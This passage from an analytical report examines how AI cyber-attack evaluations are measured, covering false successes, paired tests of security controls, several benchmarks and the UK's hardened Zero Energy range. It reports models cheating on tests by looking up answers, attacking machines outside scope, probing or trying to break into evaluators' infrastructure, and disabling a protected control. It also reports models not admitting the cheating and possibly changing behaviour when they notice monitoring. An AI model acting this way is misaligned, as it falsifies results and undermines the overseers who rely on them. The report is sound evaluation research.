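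More attempts may also mean fewer tokens for each. AISI found a minimum of 30 million tokens on The Last Ones, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens would all have failed, while a single run of 100 million could have succeeded. For tasks with persistent environments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found modest average gains from splitting a large budget into ten attempts. On coding tasks in a terminal, for example, the average rose from 65.7% to 72.0%, but Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. The study did not run this comparison on its cyber tasks.

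### False successes

A false success is a run that passes the success check even though the model did not carry out the intended attack. A few false successes hardly affect the score of a model that succeeds most of the time, but they can outnumber the real successes of a model that succeeds twice in a hundred runs.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models try to pass cyber tests by prohibited means. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. AISI used a language model to check the record of each run for cheating. Without being prompted to cheat, the models had searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

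All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8% for Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The rates count attempts, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. As far as it knows, those results include none.

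An evaluator with less careful checks could be badly misled. Suppose a model attempts a range 100 times and truly succeeds twice. In 12 of the other runs it tries to cheat, and in 3 of those the cheating works and nobody notices. The evaluator then records a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2%, and 3 of the 5 recorded successes are false.

The error also makes defences look weaker, because a model that has found the answer on the internet never has to get past the defence. If a defence cuts true successes from 2 to 1 but leaves the 3 false ones, the recorded total falls from 5 to 4. Relative success under defence then appears to be 0.8, although the true value is 0.5. The table shows how the error shrinks as the true success rate rises, with false successes held at 3.

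| True successes in 100 undefended runs | Recorded successes | Share of recorded successes that are false | Apparent relative success when the true value is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 23 | 13% | 0.57 |
| 60 | 63 | 5% | 0.52 |

The assumption that a quarter of cheating attempts succeed is only illustrative, but false successes do occur at comparable rates. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's past evaluation records for successful cheating. At least 4.8% of runs on an internal set of tasks based on published vulnerabilities had passed by cheating. The models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic check had accepted this. At least 0.3% of runs on a public set of CTFs had passed because models looked up flags and walkthroughs online. The large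 difference suggests that an evaluator can't use a false-success rate from someone else's test.

Evaluators sometimes leave the answer where agents can find it. CAISI discovered that agents had found one solution in a configuration file that included it by accident. Better task design can remove many such shortcuts. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, an update to a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities, reports that two fixes to its tests lowered agents' success rates by preventing cheating.

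Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

A low success rate also makes successes easier to check. If an evaluator records 5 successes in 100 runs, someone can read all five transcripts in full, which would be much more work with 63. This removes false successes without a review of every failed run.

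Defended runs may need closer review than undefended ones. The most persistent cheating AISI describes happened in a task that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but a defence that closes the only intended route also makes a task impossible. A model that responds in the same way could add false successes to the runs in which the defence worked.

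## Switching preventive controls on and off

To measure the effect of a preventive control, an evaluator can use a paired design, running the same tasks with the control off and then on while keeping the model, budget and everything else the same. Any gap between p_u and p_d that is too large to be due to chance then comes from the control. Preventive controls suit this design well because they don't react to the attacker, so every defended run faces the same obstacle.

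Pairing can also reduce the number of runs. Detecting a fall in success rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs with the control and 200 without if the runs are unpaired. About 75 tasks, each attempted once with the control and once without, would be enough if the model's results were perfectly repeatable and the control defeated half of the attacks that used to work, because the evaluator only has to look at the tasks whose result changed. Real models are less consistent, so the reduction is smaller. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of repeated runs needed on a single cyber range, because no run with the control corresponds to a particular run without it.

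### Difference and ratio

An evaluator can summarise the result with relative success under defence (the ratio p_d / p_u) or with the difference (p_u − p_d), and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose the freight company starts requiring a second login step for administrators. One model's success rate falls from 80% to 50%, and a weaker model's falls from 20% to 5%. The stronger model's drop is larger by difference, at 30 percentage points against 15, but the weaker model's is larger by ratio, because it kept only 0.25 of its success while the stronger model kept 0.625.

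The difference is the number of attacks the control stops per hundred attempts, which helps someone decide whether the control is worth its price. It is a poor way to compare models, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time without the control can't lose more than 20 points. The ratio is better for judging whether stronger models cope better with a control, but it is unstable when p_u is small. If a model succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts without the control, one extra success in 100 attempts with it changes the ratio by 0.25. Neither summary shows how likely an attack is to succeed with the control on, so evaluators should always report p_u and p_d as well.

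### Keeping access to a compromised machine

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design to test persistence, which means keeping access to a machine after the original way in is gone. The agent starts with a restricted account on an already compromised machine. It has to install a harmless test program or a new way to log in that still works after the evaluator revokes the original access, restarts services or reboots the machine. An attempt fails if it damages the machine's legitimate services.

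In 128 of the benchmark's 203 core tasks, the software has a built-in security control that the evaluator can switch on. The researchers left out the other tasks because adding artificial controls would have been unrealistic. They call the built-in controls "active defences", but here they count as preventive controls because nobody watches the machine or responds. Five agents attempted each of the 128 tasks three times with the control off and three times with it on. In each setting, a task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The ratios below are calculated from the published counts.

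| Agent | Solved, controls off | Solved, controls on | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 (40.6%) | 17 (13.3%) | 27.3 points | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 (40.6%) | 14 (10.9%) | 29.7 points | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 (34.4%) | 13 (10.2%) | 24.2 points | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 (33.6%) | 11 (8.6%) | 25.0 points | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) | 13.3 points | 0.29 |

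The counts for all five agents are consistent with a single ratio of about 0.29 between successes with the controls on and successes with them off. The controls therefore prevented roughly seven in ten successes, and there is no good evidence that any of these agents coped with them better than the others. Kimi K2.6's success fell by only half as much as the other agents', but that is mostly because it had less success to lose, and its ratio is in the middle of the group. The falls are too large to be due to chance, even for Kimi K2.6.

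The totals mostly reflect one kind of control. In 73 of the 128 tasks, the control checks for a valid cryptographic signature before software can be installed or loaded. Another 23 tasks use policies that restrict what can run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The remaining controls cover 4 to 10 tasks each, so one of them could be almost useless without changing the overall ratio much.

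Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts can also hide part of a control's effect. If a control cut the success rate per attempt from 80% to 40%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts would fall only from 99% to 78%, a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.5. The distortion is small at the low success rates in this test, but it would grow with stronger models.

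### When an agent mistakes a refusal for an error

Chen and colleagues found that when a control blocked an action, the agents often treated it as an ordinary command error. They mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes until the attempt ended, and seldom tried a different approach. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a service correctly and tried to install it four times. Each time, the installer returned a message that authorisation was required. The agent then submitted its work, although the service had never started.

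This makes the low defended scores harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the agent understood the control but lacked the ability to get past it within its budget, or that it never realised there was a control and might do much better with a different prompt. An evaluator could check by telling the agent which control is on and running the defended tasks again. If success rose sharply, the original p_d would have been low partly because of poor elicitation. Telling the agent is also realistic, since a real attacker often knows, or can guess, which controls an organisation uses.

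Each attempt was also limited to 40 turns, which is tight for an agent that has to discover a control, abandon its first plan and carry out another. Using the same limit with controls on and off makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether a control stops an attack or only delays it past the limit. Repeating both sets of attempts with a higher limit would show this. Until then, the ratio of 0.29 describes these agents in a plain scaffold with few turns, and a better-equipped attacker might keep more of its success when controls are on.

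In one successful run against a defended target, GLM-5.2 altered a protected directory on which the control depended. A check recorded that the control was no longer intact, but the run counted as a success because it passed all 13 of the checks that determined its score. An attacker who disables a control has succeeded, but this run provides evidence about how well the control was set up and little about how it performs when intact. Reporting such runs separately would let readers tell the two apart.

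### Protections against software exploits

Evaluators have also published results for exploit development with protections on and off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome and similar browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives an input that triggers a vulnerability and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The protections include address randomisation, which makes it hard to predict where things are in memory, and a sandbox that limits the damage when part of V8's memory is corrupted.

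Seven models attempted every task with the protections off. The researchers then switched the protections on and re-ran each model only on the tasks it had solved. The table gives the difference as a share of all 898 tasks and counts tasks that were not re-run as failures.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Still solved, protections on | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 12.5 points | 0.29 |
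| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 11.0 points | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 5.7 points | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 1.7 points | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 1.3 points | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0.8 points | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 points | 0 |

Mythos Preview lost the most successes (the difference) but the smallest share of them (the ratio). The ratio is more informative here because GLM-5.1 had only 4 successes to lose. At least among the top three models, those with more undefended successes also kept a larger share of them, unlike the agents in *CyberPersistBench*. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is only moderately strong evidence, because chance would produce one that large about 3% of the time.

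The zeros call for caution because they come from few re-runs. If Opus 4.6 had the same ratio as Mythos Preview, it would fail all 15 of its re-runs less than 1% of the time, so its true ratio is very probably lower. With that same ratio, GLM-5.1 would fail all 4 of its re-runs about a quarter of the time, so its true ratio remains almost unknown.

The ratios also vary widely by kind of software. On V8, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes, while GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 kept 8 of 22 and Mythos Preview kept 3 of 12. There were too few kernel successes to tell which model is better there, but the kernel results are a reason not to assume that a model's ratio against one set of protections will apply to another.

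Re-running only the solved tasks saves a lot of money, but it biases the ratio downwards. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a protection has no effect. The model solves about 50 tasks with the protection off, then about 25 of those 50 when the evaluator re-runs them with it on, so the protection appears to halve the model's success. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, so some of the lost successes may have been luck. An evaluator can correct for this by also re-running the solved tasks with the protections off. If 40 of the 50 succeed again without the protection and 20 succeed with it, the better estimate of the ratio is 20/40, not 20/50.

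The success check may bias the results in the same direction. An exploit counted as a success only if it used the vulnerability that the task was about. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised code execution in 226 tasks without protections, but used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of them. This rule is reasonable for a study of one flaw, but it means the benchmark records a failure when a protection blocks the intended vulnerability and the agent takes control of the machine through another one.

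Lee and Brumley (2026) argue against disabling protections that real software uses, such as the V8 sandbox, because doing so changes which capability the test measures. Their paper, *ExploitBench*, keeps modern defences on and divides exploitation into 16 separately scored steps. An exploit for unprotected software may indeed involve quite different work, but an evaluator who never switches the protection off can't tell how many attacks it prevents. Scoring intermediate steps with the protection on and off would show both how far a model gets against real defences and how much the protection hinders it, but would require twice as many runs.

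### Defended tests without a matching baseline

Several benchmarks include defences but don't run the same targets without them. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes three vulnerable web applications, each behind a different web application firewall, which filters the requests that reach a website. Seven models made up to five attempts at each target, and none succeeded. The researchers concluded that current models could not bypass such defences.

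The firewalls may not explain all of the failures, because the models also did poorly without them. On 17 other web targets with no firewall, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7, and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. If the three protected targets were typical of those 17 and the firewalls did nothing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still fail all three about 20% of the time. The weakest models were almost certain to fail with or without firewalls, which is close to a floor effect.

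The result is still some evidence that the firewalls worked. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe the flaws behind the firewalls as simple, so the stronger models would probably have solved at least one target without a firewall. Repeating the attempts with the firewalls removed would have settled the question with little extra work. For each model, just 5 successes in 15 undefended attempts would have differed significantly from 0 in 15. The models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2025, so the zeros are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

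Agents scored higher in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Four of the networks also have endpoint protection, which the researchers call host defences. Some of it blocks common attack tools. On one network, a monitoring program quarantines suspicious files and stops processes that it classifies as malicious. Six agents had up to 500 steps and two hours to take over as many machines as they could.

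Across all eight networks, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks on average over three runs, and the other five agents completed between 5.7% and 15.0%. The researchers report no separate score for the four networks with host defences and no runs with those defences switched off, so these figures are neither p_u nor p_d. Comparing the four networks that have host defences with the four that don't wouldn't isolate the defences' effect, because the networks also differ in layout and in the attack steps they require.

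In the run records, when antivirus software removed a file that an agent had planted, the agent could sometimes change its approach and quickly regain access. Liu, Dai and colleagues infer that simple blocking based on known malicious files is often insufficient. "Often" is hard to assess without a count of how many times agents tried to regain access and failed.

The success check also limited how much these defences could lower the score. A machine counted as compromised once the agent had written a marker file to it, in a protected folder if the task required full administrative control. The machine would still count if the defensive software removed the agent a minute later, so the defences could help only by acting before the agent wrote the file or by stopping it from reaching further machines. *CyberPersistBench* would record the same intrusion as a failure, because the agent has to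 keep its access.

### Controls in combination

A paired test of one control doesn't show how well that control will work alongside others. Suppose there are two routes to the freight company's payroll database, a stolen administrator's password and an unpatched server. If the company adds only the second login step, the attacker uses the server, and if it only patches the server, the attacker uses the password. Each control, tested alone, might have a ratio close to 1, yet together they stop the attack. An evaluator who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth having.

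If two controls each halve the attack success rate by blocking the same attacks, using both still only halves it. Multiplying the two ratios of 0.5 would give 0.25, which is correct only if each control also stops half of the attacks that get past the other.

Testing every combination is the safest approach, but five controls have 32 combinations. A smaller plan is to test each control alone, then switch them all on and remove each one in turn. With five controls, that takes 12 conditions, including all off and all on. Testing each control alone shows which ones work by themselves, and removing each from the full set shows which ones the others can't replace. Wang and colleagues built *ExploitGym* so that they could switch each protection separately, but their published results compare all of a task's protections off with the standard set on, which doesn't show which protection had the most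 effect.

### Tasks that a control makes impossible

A task that a control has made impossible can't distinguish a strong attacker from a weak one. Chen and colleagues used human-written reference solutions to confirm that all 203 of their core tasks were solvable, but they describe no equivalent check with the controls on. If the controls had made 60 of the 128 tasks impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol's 17 successes would be 13.3% of all the tasks but 25% of the solvable ones.

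Other tests have the same gap. The firewalls in *PACEbench* had no publicly known weaknesses, so each model had to find a new way past them, and nobody had shown that this was possible. In *ExploitGym*, some vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit even with the protections off. One of its kernel controls also blocks ordinary programs from reaching parts of the kernel.

To show that a defended task is solvable, an evaluator can have an expert solve it with the control on or find a run in which any model did. If no expert or model succeeds, the task may still be solvable, so some tasks will remain uncertain. An impossible task only makes every model look weaker in a comparison of models, but it belongs in the results of a test of the control, because closing the attacker's only route is the best result a preventive control can achieve.

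## Hardened networks with no planted route

The people who build a cyber range usually know how to get through it because they planted the route. SpecterOps (2026) advertises ranges with "known completion paths" for testing AI models. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges used in some of its earlier research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that those earlier AISI ranges had a weak path built in.

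Builders can instead secure the whole network without planting a route in. A single control can make a task impossible, and securing everything may make the entire range impossible to break into. Nobody can be sure a way in exists until somebody finds one.

### What a failure and a success are worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is strong, meaning that it would break into any network with a usable route. If the range has a planted route, a failure shows that the model isn't strong. If there is only an even chance that a route exists, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 33%, because a strong model would also have failed if there was no route. If the chance of a route is 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%. The evaluator therefore learns less from a failure when the network is better hardened.

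A success is easier to interpret because it proves that a route existed and that the model found it, even though nobody had planted one. It is also less likely to come from memory. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* points out that many tests rely on flaws with public write-ups, so a model can score well partly by repeating what it has read.

Evaluators can't score runs against the usual list of milestones, because they don't know the route in advance. They also can't reject a success because the model took an unintended route, since they didn't intend any. Attacking the evaluation software would still be cheating, but the model may exploit any weakness in the simulated network, including one the builders left by mistake.

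### How AISI set up Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy is the most prominent test of this kind. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its aim as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a "threat-modelled, security design reviewed enterprise network". (Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, then choosing protections to match.)

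The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines belong to three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. An attacker who takes over the corporate forest therefore doesn't automatically control the research one.

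Help Net Security lists some of the other protections. Staff use single sign-on, so one central service checks their identity for many systems. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages harder to forge or read. Endpoint protection runs automatically.

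Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security testing tools. The machine had a network connection but no account in the company's domains. The goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. The model proved this by submitting the correct password hash for the domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this type can itself be used to log in. Success was therefore as simple to check as in a CTF, even though the attack was much longer.

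AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints. It monitored their actions separately to keep them within the bounds of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. It also switched off internet access. In an earlier exercise with seven models, two ranges and 122 runs, AISI had left the internet on to match what a capable human attacker could use. Agents in AISI's cyber testing then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testing offline removes that danger and stops models from looking up answers, but it also denies them a resource that a real attacker would have.

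### The results

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

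Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result therefore puts the rate above about 78% with 95% confidence. For n runs that all succeed, the general formula is:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, the bound is about 76%. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because the interruption had nothing to do with the model. Counting that run as a failure would still give a bound of about 66%.

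Like the bounds from a string of failures, these bounds apply only to the network tested. By the same formula, beating one network out of one shows only that the models could probably beat more than 5% of similar networks, and that conclusion requires AISI's network to have been chosen at random from them, which it wasn't.

AISI has no undefended version of Zero Energy, so it can't calculate relative success under defence directly. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a lower bound is enough. Relative success is p_d divided by the undefended success rate, which can't exceed 100%, so it is at least as high as p_d and therefore also above about 78%. The protections that were on did little to reduce the model's final success rate, although they may have slowed it by many hours.

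Without a baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network with the protections removed, we can't tell whether the protections caused its failures. Those failures are more informative now that the Astra models have got through, because we know the range is solvable. Even if Sol made only three attempts, equally capable models would produce three failures by Sol and twelve successes by the Astra models only about 0.2% of the time. AISI could also use the routes that the Astra models found to define milestones and measure how far Sol got, though Sol may have been on a different route.

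The success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's time and cost about two-fifths as much.

### A head start from a router error

A configuration error in the range's router limits the result more than any other caveat. AISI designed the range so that a model would first have to take over one of the company's outward-facing machines. Because of the error, the models could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check logins) directly from their starting machine, though they still had no passwords. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise" in the statement that Mathur quotes.

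All 23 successes therefore came from attackers who had skipped the outer layer. The success rates are conditional on that, like those from runs that start halfway along an attack. Nobody has yet shown that a route exists through the network as AISI designed it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, from another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the goal. If a model fails on the corrected version, AISI will again have to ask whether a route existed.

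The result still has some value despite the error. A real attacker may get inside with a stolen password, and real routers have mistakes in them too. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed this one. Even from the better position the error gave them, the models had no working account and still faced the separate forests, the restricted administration and the endpoint protection.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If the model, budget and goal stay the same, the difference between the two success rates will show how much protection the outer layer adds.

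### Other missing protections

AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a family of Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of a machine's memory. They didn't work well on the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. One of these protections, Credential Guard, protects login secrets held in memory. The test's goal was to obtain a login secret, so turning Credential Guard off may have made the test easier. It would have made a difference only if a model's route depended on taking such secrets from a running machine, and even then the model might have found another route. AISI could measure the effect by running the test with and without the protections on hardware that supports them.

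The patches dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the machines were at least ten weeks out of date. Full patching might have closed a flaw that the models used. Many real networks are patched no better, though. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises the NCSC's annual review, which found that even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which a patch was already available. The old patches therefore weaken the claim that the network followed best practice more than they weaken the comparison with an ordinary company.

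There was also no security team or AI defender to respond. A typical run lasted 15 hours or more, long enough for a team to intervene if it had noticed the attack. The results can't be used to estimate how often a team would have done so.

The range differed from a real company's network in some ways that could make it either easier or harder to attack. It was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no accumulation of old systems. AISI says that a network with no cloud component is unusual today. A small network takes less time to explore, but many weaknesses come from users and old systems. The models also only had to obtain one credential, not steal the research or keep their access.

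Other conditions probably limited the models' performance. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, which it regards as a minimum. The success rate on this range can hardly rise further, so any extra ability would show only in faster runs or in success on a harder network.

### What the NCSC concluded

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises organisations on computer security, published a response alongside AISI's results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

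Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The test doesn't show this directly, because it used a simulated network that he noted may be more secure than many live ones. But a model that can find an unplanted route through a reviewed design should generally do at least as well where passwords are weak and patches are missing.

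The step is plausible but not certain. The models had a head start, and an ordinary company may have cloud services and a monitoring team that Zero Energy lacked. But the claim is only about "some share", so a few badly protected companies would make it true. The NCSC's own incident records also support it, since most of the successful attacks in its annual review still used familiar weaknesses. The AI use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack, so Zero Energy is evidence of models' capabilities rather than of how attackers already use them.

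Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months, according to AISI. It would then be less reassuring that AISI tested the models without their safeguards, since users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model.

The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to reduce what they expose to the internet, patch flaws within hours, protect administrators' accounts, replace old systems that they can't patch or monitor, and rehearse their response to an intrusion. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. According to Diario TI, he also said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

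### FrontierCyber

AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was badly wrong, and when a test uses only one network, a bad forecast affects the whole test. FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real products with no planted flaws, spreads that risk across many targets, including phones, databases, hosted software services and live networks. The model receives a starting point and a goal that Irregular can verify, but no hints about where to look.

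Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular predicts how hard it will be and labels it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Help Net Security describes what goes into the prediction:

- the programming language and how much of the code the model can see
- how many people have already examined the system, and how often they have found flaws
- how many steps a working attack would need
- how strong the defences in the way are

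For a phone or other device, Irregular starts from the score of similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it. It then compares the predictions with what models achieve.

Irregular places tripwires in the system so that it can give partial credit without knowing the route. These are distinctive strings, files, app names or database entries that a model should be able to see only after getting past some protection. For example, a browser on a phone shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably got past the browser's limits. Unlike a milestone, which marks a step on a known route, a tripwire marks a place that no attacker should be able to reach. Tripwires miss any progress that doesn't touch them, so human experts and a scoring agent also review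 what the model did.

Because real products change, the difficulty of a challenge can change too, a problem simulated networks don't have. A new patch can make a challenge harder, and a public report of a flaw can suddenly make it much easier. Irregular therefore fixes the software versions, challenges and scoring rules in a dated snapshot, and compares models only within the same snapshot.

In September 2026, Irregular reported that on the same snapshot of 226 challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

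| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions ranked the challenges poorly by difficulty. Sol did slightly better as predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Someone who relied on the labels could easily misjudge what a model's success on a Hard challenge meant. This doesn't affect the comparison between the models, because both attempted the same challenges.

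Only the Elite band differs from the others, and its scores of zero are hard to interpret because some of those products may have had no flaw that would achieve the goal. The successes are much stronger evidence. Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the product's makers), including one in the latest release of a widely used database system.

### Three uses of "hardened"

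Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The findings are compatible because Irregular and AISI used "hardened" to describe different things.

The protections in AISI's hardened network came largely from how its builders arranged and configured existing products: who could log in where, which systems trusted each other, and how they protected their traffic. Irregular tested individual products, and its article doesn't define "fully hardened". The phrase must mean more than up to date, since Astra successfully attacked the latest version of the database. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would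 ordinarily also have to escape before controlling the machine. This suggests that a fully hardened target is one with all its layers of protection switched on.

A company can run hardened products on a network that isn't hardened, or the reverse. The freight company's database might have no exploitable flaws while every clerk can log in as its administrator. The company could also restrict access carefully but run a database with an undiscovered flaw. An attacker who can't break a product may still get through a network by exploiting how its parts work together, so success on Zero Energy doesn't imply success against a fully protected browser.

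OpenAI's tests are harder to reconcile with Irregular's finding. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, expert testers ran Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

| Tester | What was hardened | Human involvement | GPT-6 Astra's result |
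|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A small company network | None during the attack | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| Irregular | Individual products and devices | None during the attack | No success against "fully hardened" targets |
| OpenAI | One browser and one operating system | Expert testers | Succeeded against both |

Expert help may account for part of the difference, since a skilled tester can choose a promising target or steer a model away from a dead end. The products may also have differed in how well they were protected. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run Astra without expert help on the browser and operating system that OpenAI used, with the same protections on.

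## Measuring detection and stealth

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted about 15 hours, so a first alert in the second hour would have given a security team about 13 hours to step in, while one in the last ten minutes would have given it almost no chance. Help Net Security's account doesn't include alert counts or times. Evaluators can collect both without adding a defender, and often without running extra attacks.

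### Recording alerts during ordinary runs

The evaluator installs monitoring software on the range, sets it to report suspicious activity without blocking it, and runs the attack as usual. Because the alerts have no consequences, the model faces the same task as before, and its success rate is still p_u. The log then shows when the first alert came and whether the model had already reached its goal. Here are four invented runs on the freight company's network:

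| Run | First alert | Goal reached | Warning before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 h 10 min | None |
| B | 20 min | 4 h | 3 h 40 min |
| C | 2 h 25 min | 2 h 30 min | 5 min |
| D | 5 min | Never | Not applicable |

The model succeeded in three runs out of four, but only in run A did it succeed before any alert. A team that needs 30 minutes to cut off an intruder could have stopped run B but would have been too late for run C. The evaluator can estimate from the log alone that such a team would have reduced the successes from three to two, assuming it acts on the first alert and responds correctly.

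A run with no alerts has no time to first alert, and leaving such runs out of the average makes the monitoring look faster than it is. It is better to report the share of runs still without an alert after each hour, as medical researchers do for patient survival. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what counts as an alert, because security products record many trivial events and a single scan can set off dozens of alerts that an analyst would treat as one.

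If the evaluator keeps the raw records of network traffic and machine activity, others can later apply new detection rules to the same attacks, which takes much less work than repeating the runs.

The method fails if the model notices the monitoring and reacts to it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy machine after selecting it, whereas a language model can take signs of deception as a reason to go elsewhere. A model that finds a monitoring program on a machine might likewise change its plans. Evaluators can reduce this risk by collecting data outside the machines the model can inspect, and they can search the transcripts for signs that it noticed the monitoring.

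### Penalties and instructions to stay quiet

An evaluator could also build detection into the score, for example by taking 0.1 points off each success for every alert. If the model doesn't know about the penalty, its behaviour stays the same, and the score contains less information than the log. A model that always succeeds and always sets off five alerts would average 0.5. So would a model that succeeds half the time and never sets off any, although a defender would have to deal with them quite differently.

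Ending the run at the first alert is a harsher penalty. It assumes a defender who responds instantly and correctly to every alert, and it discards whatever the model would have done next. With a log of complete runs, the evaluator can work out the result for both that defender and slower ones.

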